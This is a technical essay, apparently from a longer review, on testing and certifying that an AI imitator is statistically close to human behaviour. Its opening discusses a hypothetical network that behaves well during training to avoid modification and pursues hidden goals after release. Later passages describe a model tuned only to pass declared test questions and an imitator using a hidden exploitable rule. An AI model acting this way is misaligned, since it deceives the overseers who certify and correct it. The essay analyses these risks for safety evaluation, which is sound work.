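Hubinger and colleagues described a more worrying possibility in 2019, though mainly for systems that learn from rewards. A network might contain a process with its own goals that behaves well during training to avoid being changed, then acts on those goals after release. Such a model would also pass a distribution test if it treated the test as training. Cohen and Hutter answer that a process which only ever approves a human-like output does no more than a constant "yes" would, so training should gradually remove it. They also see no reason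 for it to form beliefs about a world that lasts beyond the next update. They admit that the first answer depends on the network's design and isn't conclusive.

Cohen and Hutter find other scenarios even less plausible. In one, an imitator could start writing a story about a superintelligence and then act out the plot. They point out that the imitator is copying a human author, who can describe a takeover in a story but can't write a plan that would work in reality.

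Readers of a linked post of Cohen and Hutter's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum attacked the premise about people instead. One commenter agreed that imitation is probably safe but thought the argument weak. He wrote that nobody has ever controlled humanity because nobody has been able to, so we have no data on what people would do with that power. He would be surprised if fewer than a tenth of people, given the chance, wanted to acquire $10 trillion without broad consent. He thought imitators are safe mainly because they won't be that powerful. Another commenter objected that some extremists do want mass death, and that somebody could train a model to imitate them. A defender of the paper replied that such groups are unlikely to have the most powerful models, and that most people who would like a smaller population wouldn't kill anyone to get it.

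The first objection seems more serious for a certificate. It means that p is unknown in the situations where the harm would be greatest, so even a perfect imitation would leave the risk unknown. The objection matters less for Cohen and Hutter's conclusion about extinction, since very few people would choose to kill everyone, including their own families. Their argument supports the claim that a pure imitator is unlikely to deliberately wipe out humanity, but it gives no figure for lesser harms. It also doesn't cover models that developers have further optimised for long-term goals, which Cohen and Hutter consider dangerous.

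### Prompts outside the test

Even when testers can collect enough human samples for a certificate, it applies only to the prompts in the test. Suppose it shows an average distance of 0.01 over a range of emails. If customers send each kind of email at most ten times as often as the testers did, the average distance for customers is at most 0.1. The certificate puts no limit on the distance for kinds of email the testers never sent.

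The model may also fail completely on a few prompts without moving the average much. Ordinary customers would rarely send those prompts, but an attacker could look for them and send only those.

Closeness on one kind of task is weak evidence of closeness on another. Binz and colleagues found that further training moved models away from people in every domain they examined, but by different amounts, with the largest gaps in language experiments and reasoning. New situations also keep arising after release. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

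## Which weaker claims of similarity can be certified with feasible samples?

Certifying closeness in total variation distance takes many samples because the claim covers every event, meaning every possible yes-or-no question about an output. Four possible replies give sixteen events, but a million give about 10^301,030. Nearly all of these are arbitrary collections of replies that nobody would think of checking. A developer who declares a list of events beforehand and claims closeness only on those needs far fewer samples.

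### A list of yes-or-no measurements

Suppose the shop writes down 1,000 yes-or-no questions about a reply, such as whether it offers a refund or mentions the deadline. Each question is a simple distinguisher. The difference between how often the clerks' replies and the model's replies get a "yes" measures how well that question separates them.

For a single question and m independent replies, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the observed rate is off by more than t. The limit is 2e^(−2mt²). With 1,000 questions, the chance that at least one rate is off by that much is at most 1,000 times as large. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives

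m = ln(2 × 1,000/0.05) / (2t²).

For t = 0.01, the formula gives about 53,000. That many human replies are enough to estimate all 1,000 human rates to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, and 53,000 model replies do the same for the model. These figures include the constants. The formula doesn't depend on n, the number of possible outcomes, so the required sample size is the same for a list of four stock replies as for 250-token emails with 10^1277 possible texts.

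With 53,000 replies from each side, the error in the gap between the human and model rates can reach about 0.014, because both rates are uncertain. Model replies are cheap, so the developer can collect millions and bring the error close to 0.01 without collecting more human replies.

A longer list requires few extra replies. A list of a million questions takes about 88,000. But if the list contains every event on a million outcomes, the formula gives about 3.5 billion replies, which is again on the order of n/ε², the number needed to learn the whole distribution.

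A test that tolerates small differences needs far fewer samples here than it does for full closeness. Suppose the developer declares a margin of 0.03, knows the model's rates almost exactly, and passes the model if no observed gap exceeds 0.02. With 53,000 human replies, the certificate is then both complete and sound for the questions on the list, since a model whose true gaps are all at most 0.01 passes at least 95% of the time, and a model with any true gap above 0.03 fails at least 95% of the time.

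Some infinite lists of questions need even fewer samples. One example is "is the reply longer than x words?" for every x. About 18,400 replies are enough to estimate the rate of yes answers for every x to within 0.01, because the questions are so closely related. Statisticians measure this with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of replies that the questions can divide in every possible way. For any single reply, the answer is yes for some x and no for others, but no x gives yes for the shorter of two replies and no for the longer. The dimension is therefore 1. In general, the number of samples needed is on the order of the dimension divided by ε².

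The same rule covers distinguishers that are small neural networks, though the number of replies needed rises quickly. A class of networks with a million weights typically has a dimension of at least about a million, so covering it at ε = 0.1 takes on the order of 100 million replies. The developer also has to find the best distinguisher in the class, which may be computationally infeasible. If one trained network fails to tell the model from people, another of the same size might still succeed.

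### What a list leaves out

A model could match people exactly on all 1,000 questions and still be at distance 1/2 from them. The questions sort the possible emails into groups with the same answers, and a large difference within a group can go undetected, as it can within Anubis's buckets. The thief who reads half of the shop's replies as a signal would also go unnoticed unless the questions included his secret list.

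A developer who knows the questions can also train the model to match people on only those questions. An auditor could make this harder by drawing the questions at random from a much larger pool after training.

Ignoring some differences can be an advantage, however. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of two answers that recommend the same radiation therapy in slightly different words. Total variation distance treats them as different outcomes, although the difference wouldn't matter to a patient. The paper's test converts each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then checks whether outputs from different sources are less alike than outputs from the same source. As Rauba et al. point out, finding no difference in these similarity scores doesn't imply that the full text distributions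 are identical. With a small sample, it isn't good evidence of similar meaning either.

### Does training already produce limited closeness?

Language models learn by next-token prediction. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that, for recurrent neural networks, this training defeats a whole class of distinguishers. These networks read a text one token at a time and carry a memory forward.

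Their distinguishers take as input the beginning of a document and the k tokens that follow, and output 0 or 1. A distinguisher's advantage is how often it outputs 1 when the model generates those k tokens minus how often it outputs 1 on the document's real continuation, averaged over documents and positions within them. A model is ε-indistinguishable from the training distribution if no distinguisher within given limits on size and running time has an advantage larger than ε in either direction.

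The proof uses any successful distinguisher to build a better model. If a distinguisher has advantage α, making the continuations it flags less likely under the model lowers the next-token loss by at least α²/4k. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. The improved model is only moderately larger than the original.

The training procedure therefore doesn't need a distinguisher. It finds the network with the lowest loss at one size, then does the same at a slightly larger size. If the loss falls by less than ε²/4k, no distinguisher in the class can have an advantage above ε against the smaller network. The loss can fall by ε²/4k or more only a limited number of times, since it starts at a finite value and can't go below zero. If the starting size is picked at random from a wide enough range, the first two sizes are enough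 with probability at least 0.9.

Comparing two losses also avoids the problem with the Psych-201 scores, because subtracting one loss from the other cancels the part due to people's own unpredictability.

The final network has on the order of

k²(s + k)/ε⁴

nodes, where s is the size limit for distinguishers. With k = 10, s = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about a billion nodes, however long the documents are. The running time is far worse. The theorem allows the network to take longer than the distinguishers by a factor of (k·2^k)^(k/ε²), up to a constant in the exponent, which is about 10^4,000 in the example. Cao and Vempala think that something like this is unavoidable for certain texts. If documents list the prime factors of huge numbers, a small distinguisher can check the factors by multiplying them, while finding them is believed to be intractable.

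The theorem concerns the distribution that produced the training documents. If those came from the web, the result doesn't cover how the shop's clerks would answer a new customer. It also covers only the next k tokens after a real beginning, not what happens after the model has been continuing its own text for a long time. The proof assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss over the whole distribution, and Cao and Vempala leave open how many documents that would take. The theorem gives a developer with an ordinary language model reason to expect some closeness to the training text, but it doesn't supply a value of ε to put on a certificate.

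### A safety argument from limited distinguishers

Even so, some people who discuss the safety of imitation think that indistinguishability to a chosen class of distinguishers could support a safety case. Suppose the person being imitated accepts correction and would never seize control of the laboratory. Even a fairly simple distinguisher could recognise an attempt to seize control as unlike that person. So if no distinguisher in the class can tell the imitator from the person, the imitator must not be making such an attempt.

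The argument holds only if the distinguisher judges well in situations that never arose in training. It can also fail when an imitator's outputs look normal but have an unusual cause. Suppose clerks unpredictably grant half of all borderline refunds, while the imitator decides by a complicated secret rule based on the letters in the email. The imitator's decisions look as random as the clerks' to a distinguisher without access to the rule, but anyone who knows the rule can write an email that always gets a refund.

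One proposed remedy is to let the distinguisher inspect the imitator's internal workings. Recognising a harmful plan might be no harder than inventing one, so a distinguisher at least as capable as the imitator ought to notice it. The main objection is that developers may have to decide whether to use imitators long before anyone has a distinguisher that good, and today nobody can read a large network's plans reliably enough to issue a certificate.

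### People as judges

The Turing test uses human judges as the distinguishers. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge exchange messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then decide which was the person. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games when it was instructed to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, and in 36% without those instructions.

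A model that judges pick as the human 73% of the time passes Turing's test, but that rate is evidence against closeness, because anyone who knew it could reverse the judges' verdicts and identify the model 73% of the time. Judges would pick a close imitation about half the time. Swapping the model and the person changes the chance that a judge picks a given seat from 73% to 27%, a difference of 46 points. The swap replaces two participants, so at least one of the replacements must account for 23 points or more. If we take the observed rate at face value, the total variation distance between the model's conversations and people's is therefore at least 0.23.

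Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, won 49 of 108 games against undergraduates, or 45%. This was not significantly below half, so it counted as a pass. But the 90% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 53%, so the result would fail an equivalence test that required a win rate between 40% and 60%. Jones and Bergen recognise the problem of confirming a null hypothesis, and they included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could detect a difference. ELIZA won only 23% of its games, so the judges were not merely guessing, but we can't infer from this how small a difference they could have detected.

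Even a win rate of exactly 50%, measured over millions of games, wouldn't show that human judges can't tell the model from a person. If half of the judges were always right and half always wrong, the average would still be 50%. The games were also short, with a median of eight messages, and in 61% of them the judge made small talk. Judges did best when they said something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions, but few did. A certificate against human judges in general would have to cover the best of these strategies, not the average one.

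*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) ran a Turing test in Finland and predicted that judges would beat chance. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. But even if judges were right 60% of the time, a standard test with only 33 decided verdicts would fail to detect their advantage over chance in nearly three studies out of four.

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had a system imitate one of the co-authors, using ten years of that person's private messages, with friends and colleagues as judges. The judges chose the system over a friend who was also impersonating the co-author in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the real co-author over the system in 13 of 20. Wellyanto and colleagues note that neither result can be distinguished from chance with so few rounds. They also cite an earlier experiment in which imitations did far better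 against strangers than against people who knew the target. Whether a system passes therefore always depends on who the judges are, and a shop's regular customers might notice things that paid strangers don't.

Programs can judge conversations too. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment as a fixed test for automated judges. These judges can read far more transcripts than people can, but they can't choose what to ask next because the conversations are already recorded.

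### Making the model prove itself on chosen quantities

Researchers have developed tests of whether a model can replace human annotators (people who label data), and these tests put the burden of proof on the model. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents one that needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 labelled items. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the rest.

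A tie counts for both the model and the person. The null hypothesis is that the model's share of wins and ties is lower than the person's by at least a margin ε. The model beats an annotator if this hypothesis is rejected after a correction for multiple tests, and it passes overall if it beats at least half of the annotators. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Experts get the widest margin because replacing them saves the most money, which would be a poor reason to widen a safety margin.

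They tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some prompting method, but success depended heavily on what was being labelled. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour features but struggled with shape features.

The test suits its purpose, but a model can pass it without being close to people. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels chosen from a fixed set, the ideal model always gives the majority's answer. If annotators split 60 to 40 on every item, that model is at distance 0.4 from them.

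He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, use TOST instead. They replace one annotator in a group with a model and test whether the group's level of agreement stays nearly the same, so a model can fail by making the group agree much more as well as much less. Their model passed on film ratings (p = 0.004), but the data did not establish equivalence on political fact-checking (p = 0.155).

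*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) returns to a one-sided test, which no longer needs the same annotators to label every item. With three labels per item, replacing one of them with the model's may raise disagreement by at most 10%. If disagreement among people is 0.40, on a scale where 1 is the level expected by chance, the group that includes the model may reach 0.44. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 71 of 201 combinations passed. With the best of several prompting methods for each combination, 95 passed, though picking the best result also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Omar and colleagues prefer a one-sided test because they don't want to reject a model for being more consistent than people. A test of whether a model resembles people should reject such a model, since too little variety is also a difference from people.

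*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) expresses similarity as a number of people. A researcher can simulate thousands of survey respondents with a model, but if the model is biased, more answers only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. If 40% of people would say yes and the model says yes 60% of the time, an interval based on a handful of simulated answers will usually include 40%, but one based on thousands will almost never include it.

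Their method uses questions that real people have already answered. It finds the largest number of simulated answers at which the model's intervals still cover the human results on nearly all of these questions. They divide this number by a factor that corrects for having widened the intervals, and interpret the result as the number of real respondents the model is worth. On 385 opinion questions, with a target of 95% coverage, GPT-4o did best of eight models and was worth about 58 people. On school mathematics questions, where models had to imitate pupils' right and wrong answers, every model was worth about 20 pupils or fewer.

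A poll of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question, which may be good enough for trying out a questionnaire. The guarantee is an average over questions similar to those used for calibration, so it could fail badly on any particular one. It also covers only one number per question, such as the average opinion. Existing data are enough to prove this modest claim, since each opinion question had at least 400 human answers and each mathematics question had at least 100.

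### Bounding the harm directly

If a reviewer can recognise a harm, the developer can test for it by reading only the model's replies, without comparing them with people's. If the model causes the harm with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N. For a harm at one in 10,000, the earlier figure of 30,000 replies makes this chance just under 5%. Seeing no harm in 30,000 trials therefore gives 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. In general, the upper limit on the rate after N trials without harm is about 3/N. If the harm occurs once, showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 47,000 trials.

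This needs no human samples, but it has conditions of its own:

- The trials must be independent and resemble real use, including any attempts by attackers.
- The reviewer must catch every failure. One who misses half of them can only claim a rate below one in 5,000.
- The model must behave in the test as it will after release, and any later change to it requires a new test.
- Failed attempts must count. If a developer tests twenty versions that each cause harm once in 10,000 trials, on average one of them will pass.

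A rate of one in 10,000 would still mean 250,000 harmful replies a day on a service with 2.5 billion daily messages. To show that the expected number is below one a day, the developer would need 7.5 billion trials without a harmful reply. That is far fewer than the 6 × 10^21 human replies that an identity test would need for the same purpose, but a reviewer checking one reply a minute would need 62,500 working years. A program would have to do the checking, and the claim would then also depend on how often the program makes mistakes.

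Engineers have faced this problem with aircraft software, where a common target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no test can demonstrate such a rate. By the formula above, a test would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 34 years on 10,000. A language model can process test emails much faster than an aircraft can log flying hours, so a billion trials may be feasible. But at such low failure rates, a small mismatch between the test emails and real ones could matter more than the number of trials.

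Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of combining several less reliable parts and multiplying their failure rates. Suppose the model writes a harmful reply once in 100,000 emails and a filter misses one harmful reply in 10,000. If that miss rate holds for this model's harmful replies, one email in a billion causes harm. But the model's worst replies may be the ones the filter can't recognise. To confirm the filter's rate on this model's harmful replies, the developer would need about 30,000 of them, all caught. Collecting those would take 3 billion emails, as many as testing the whole system directly would take.

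## Can a developer prove closeness to an auditor who does not trust it?

A developer seeking a certificate usually knows far more about its model, and often about people, than the auditor does, and it has a reason to lie. Theorists study such situations as interactive proofs. A prover knows a distribution and claims that it has some property. A verifier has a few samples of its own and can question the prover before deciding whether to believe the claim. Here the developer is the prover, the auditor is the verifier, and the claim is that people's distribution is close to the model's.

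Chiesa and Gur (2017) applied this idea to distributions in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*. If the claim is true, a prover who follows the rules must convince the verifier with probability at least 2/3. If the distribution is ε-far from having the property, no prover may convince the verifier with probability above 1/3, whatever it knows and however it cheats. A developer that answers badly or not at all gets no certificate, so the burden of proof falls on the applicant, as in an equivalence test.

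### When a claim saves the auditor work

Suppose a developer claims that clerks use only 500,000 of a million possible replies. An auditor working without help would need on the order of n/log n human replies to check this, where n is the number of possible replies, or about 72,000. In Chiesa and Gur's protocol, the developer sends a list of the 500,000 replies that clerks supposedly use, and the auditor checks a few real replies against it. If more than 10% of the replies clerks send are missing from the list, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing reply, which is enough to refute the claim.

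For exact equality, the developer's help does not reduce the number of human replies the auditor needs. Suppose the developer claims that people's distribution is the same as the model's, and the auditor can read the model's probabilities. If the claim is true, she already knows everything an honest developer knows, so she could write its messages herself. She would then be running an ordinary identity test, so she still needs the usual 100,000 human replies for a million outcomes at ε = 0.1.

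The developer can help if its model is near people but not identical to them. It sends a complete list of what it says are people's probabilities. The auditor calculates the distance between this list and the model's probabilities, which takes no samples, and then uses her own human replies to test whether the list is accurate. To pass models within 0.05 of people and fail those at 0.1, she can accept lists within 0.05 of the model and test them against people at ε = 0.05. (This ignores the small error in an honest list.) The identity test takes about 400,000 human replies, while a tolerant test without the developer's help takes 1.9 million. With a trillion outcomes, it takes 400 million instead of at least 900 billion.

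An honest developer has to collect far more human replies than the auditor saves. To write a list accurate enough to pass, it must learn people's distribution, which takes on the order of n/ε² replies, or 400 million for a million outcomes. That is about 200 times what the auditor would have needed on her own. The arrangement makes more sense when many models imitate the same people, because a list that has passed the test can be compared with any number of models without new human data.

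### Tagging a mixed batch

A list of a trillion probabilities is too long to send or check. Herman and Rothblum (2022), in *Verifying The Unseen*, found a protocol in which the verifier's samples, messages and computing time all grow only as √n, apart from logarithmic factors. It covers properties that don't depend on the names of the outcomes, such as how many replies people use or how far their distribution is from uniform. But the honest prover's computing time grew faster than any power of n. Herman and Rothblum (2023), in *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties*, reduced both its time and its samples to roughly n. Their newer protocol works like this:

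1. The auditor tosses a coin for each item in a batch. On heads she adds a human reply, and on tails she adds one picked evenly from all possible replies. She sends the batch to the developer but keeps the coin tosses secret.
2. The developer tags every reply with the approximate probability that people give it, or with "never".
3. The auditor rejects if any human reply is tagged "never". From the tags on the human replies, she works out how many different replies should have each tag. She then checks that each tag appears at the right rate among the evenly picked replies.
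4. She collects fresh human replies and counts how often they match the tagged human ones. Replies with higher claimed probabilities should match more often.

The auditor handles very common replies separately, since she can estimate their probabilities without help.

Suppose people send half of the million replies with probability 1.5 in a million each and the other half with probability 0.5 in a million each. This distribution is at distance 0.25 from uniform, but the developer claims it is uniform and tags every reply "one in a million". With 100,000 human replies in each batch, the auditor expects about 10,000 matches and finds about 12,500, so she rejects the claim.

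The developer could explain the extra matches by claiming that people use only 800,000 replies, each with probability 1.25 in a million, which predicts exactly 12,500 matches. But then people would never send a fifth of the evenly picked replies, about 20,000 of them, and in fact people send them all. To support its claim, the developer has to tag thousands of replies "never" without tagging one that came from a person, and it can't see the coin tosses that would show which those are. Its safest choices are the rarer replies, but each of those has a one in three chance of having come from a person. After a dozen such tags, the auditor has a 99% chance of catching the developer.

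The same two checks work against more complicated lies. Among the human replies with a given tag, the match count tests whether the average true probability equals the claimed one. The check on the evenly picked replies tests whether the average of 1 divided by the true probability equals 1 divided by the claimed one. Both averages can be right only if every reply with that tag has the claimed probability. Both checks are approximate because they use samples, but Herman and Rothblum prove that a developer who passes them must have given nearly honest tags.

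Whether people are close to a particular model does depend on the names of the outcomes. But the protocol also gives the auditor a set of human replies with their approximate human probabilities, which no clerk could supply. Herman and Rothblum suggest that such tagged samples may be useful for comparing two distributions. If the auditor can also read the model's probabilities for those replies, she can estimate the total variation distance by the scoring method described for long texts.

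The savings for short lists of outcomes are uncertain. For a million outcomes, √n is 1,000 and n/log n is about 72,000, but the protocol's bound also includes logarithmic factors and an unspecified power of 1/(ε₂ − ε₁), which could cancel the difference. For a trillion outcomes, the two figures are 1 million and about 36 billion, so those factors would have to be much larger to cancel it.

*How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2024) relies on cryptography instead. Its protection against cheating depends on the standard assumption that the prover can't find two inputs that a cryptographic hash function maps to the same output, so the guarantee no longer covers a prover with unlimited computing power.

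### Should the developer see the auditor's data?

The tagging protocol requires the auditor to send human replies to a company she doesn't trust. If the replies are real customer emails, this may breach privacy. Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026) ask in *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* what a verifier can still check while protecting her sample. Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one person's reply can change the probability of any conversation between the two sides.

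Du and colleagues find that strict privacy removes the advantage of secret coin tosses in protocols with one question and one answer. With 100,000 samples, and ignoring constant factors, "strict" means that one reply may change the probability of any given message from the auditor by only about 0.3%. The auditor would then probably send the same message if she drew a different sample from the same people. A developer who knows people's distribution could therefore use some shared random bits to work out a likely message itself. Du and colleagues use this to turn any such protocol into one where the auditor sends only random bits, with about the same resources.

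Secret coin tosses do help when privacy is very loose, but at that level one person's reply could change a probability by a factor of about 100,000, which is hardly any protection. (Du and colleagues withdrew further claims, about private protocols with cryptographic guarantees, after finding an error in an earlier version.)

In a public-coin protocol, the auditor sends only random bits. Her messages therefore reveal nothing about her human replies, though her final verdict can. *Public Coin Interactive Proofs for Label-Invariant Distribution Properties* (Herman, 2024) gives such a protocol for the same properties as the tagging protocol. According to Du and colleagues, it needs about n^(2/3) samples. For a trillion outcomes, that is 100 million samples, compared with 1 million for the tagging protocol. Nobody knows whether that increase is necessary.

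A verifier can also save samples by choosing what to ask people. *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers who can use the conditional queries described earlier, which restrict a source to a chosen set of outcomes. Du and colleagues report that this reduces the number of samples to a power of log n. For 250-token emails, log n is only about 2,900, so a low power of it might be practical. But it is still hard to get people to answer such queries, and testing exact equality with a known model already takes few of them without a prover.

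### Proving that a model is far from people

Proving that two distributions are far apart is much easier than proving that they are close. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for this whose number of samples doesn't grow with n. Its motivating example is a buyer who wants proof that two datasets for sale differ.

Applied to a model, the protocol is a guessing game. The auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to take a reply from a person or the model, then asks the prover which one it came from. If the two distributions are at distance d, the best guesser is right with probability (1 + d)/2. A prover who is right more often than a small distance would allow has shown that the distance is large. Herman and Rothblum had already pointed out in 2022 that a single sample is enough for a basic version of this game against the uniform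 distribution.

Suppose a critic wants to show that a model is not within 0.05 of people, and its true distance is at least 0.1. A critic with full knowledge of both sources will guess the source of a reply correctly at least 55% of the time, while at a distance of 0.05 nobody could average more than 52.5%. The auditor can distinguish the two cases in about 9,600 rounds, with a 5% chance of error either way. Only half of the rounds use a human reply, so she needs about 4,800 human replies, regardless of how many different replies are possible. If both distances were ten times smaller, she would need a hundred times as many.

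Nobody knows the exact probability that a person would write a given long email. But the auditor doesn't need to know how the critic guesses, so a trained detector can serve as the critic, and its success rate puts a lower bound on the distance between the model and people.

Canonne and colleagues also split the prover's role between two parties, one who knows only the first distribution and one who knows only the second. Each reports how probable the reply is under its own distribution, and the auditor guesses that the reply came from the distribution with the higher reported probability. The number of samples is again constant. Neither party learns anything about the other's data that it couldn't have learned from a few samples.

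None of this lets a developer prove that its model is close to people, because a prover can demonstrate that it is able to tell two sources apart but not that it is unable to. A developer playing the game to show that it can't tell them apart could guess at random. In the version with two parties, both could report the same number every time. Canonne and colleagues state that verifying closeness still takes on the order of √n samples. Without a prover, testing for closeness and testing for farness are the same task with the verdicts swapped.

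The table shows how the number of samples the auditor needs grows with n when the distances are fixed, omitting logarithmic factors in the second and third rows. "Near" and "far" mean near to and far from the uniform distribution.

| What the auditor wants to establish | Order of her samples | For a trillion outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Near, without a prover | n/log n | 36 billion |
| Near, with a prover and secret coin tosses | √n | 1 million |
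| Near, with a prover and public coin tosses | n^(2/3) | 100 million |
| Far, with a prover | constant | the same as for any n |

An auditor could still publish a certificate provisionally and invite rivals or safety researchers to use the guessing game to prove that the model is far from people. She would need only a few thousand human replies for each challenge. If no challenge succeeds, that is some evidence of closeness, but its strength depends on how capable the challengers were and how hard they tried.

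### Where the human samples come from

All the proofs of closeness require the auditor to have human samples that the developer didn't choose. A developer that supplied the samples could use its own model's outputs and then give a valid proof that the model matches them. Canonne and colleagues suggest that a prover could commit in advance to a dataset from which the verifier takes a few trusted samples. This would stop the developer from changing the data after it sees the questions, but it wouldn't show that people wrote the data. In the tagging protocol, the auditor must also keep her fresh replies hidden until the tags arrive, because a developer who had seen them could adjust its lies to produce the right number of matches.

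Canonne and colleagues call it "deeply unrealistic" in many settings to expect a verifier to have √n samples. For texts of 250 tokens, √n is about 10^638, while a regulator could perhaps collect 100,000 replies to one kind of email. So with ordinary sampling, a prover's help doesn't make it feasible to certify closeness in the worst case.

An honest developer may not have enough human data either. A list of a million outcomes requires 400 million replies to the same kind of email, while Psych-201 has only 25.9 million responses, spread over many experiments. A developer without enough data could submit its model's probabilities as its account of people. The developer would then be claiming an exact match, so a model that is only close to people could fail, as it could in an ordinary identity test. A developer who knew people's probabilities well enough to pass could use them to correct the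 model, and would then have little reason to seek a certificate for the old one.

The theorems also assume that both sides draw from the same fixed distribution. Suppose the developer learned from last year's emails, and the shop has since changed its refund policy. If the clerks' distribution has moved by 0.05, the auditor's test will reject an accurate list of how they used to write. The two sides therefore have to agree beforehand whose replies count, which emails those replies answer and when the replies were written. A mismatch doesn't help a dishonest developer, because the auditor checks every claim against her own samples. But a list of people's probabilities, however much work it took to compile, can certify new models only while people keep answering the same way.
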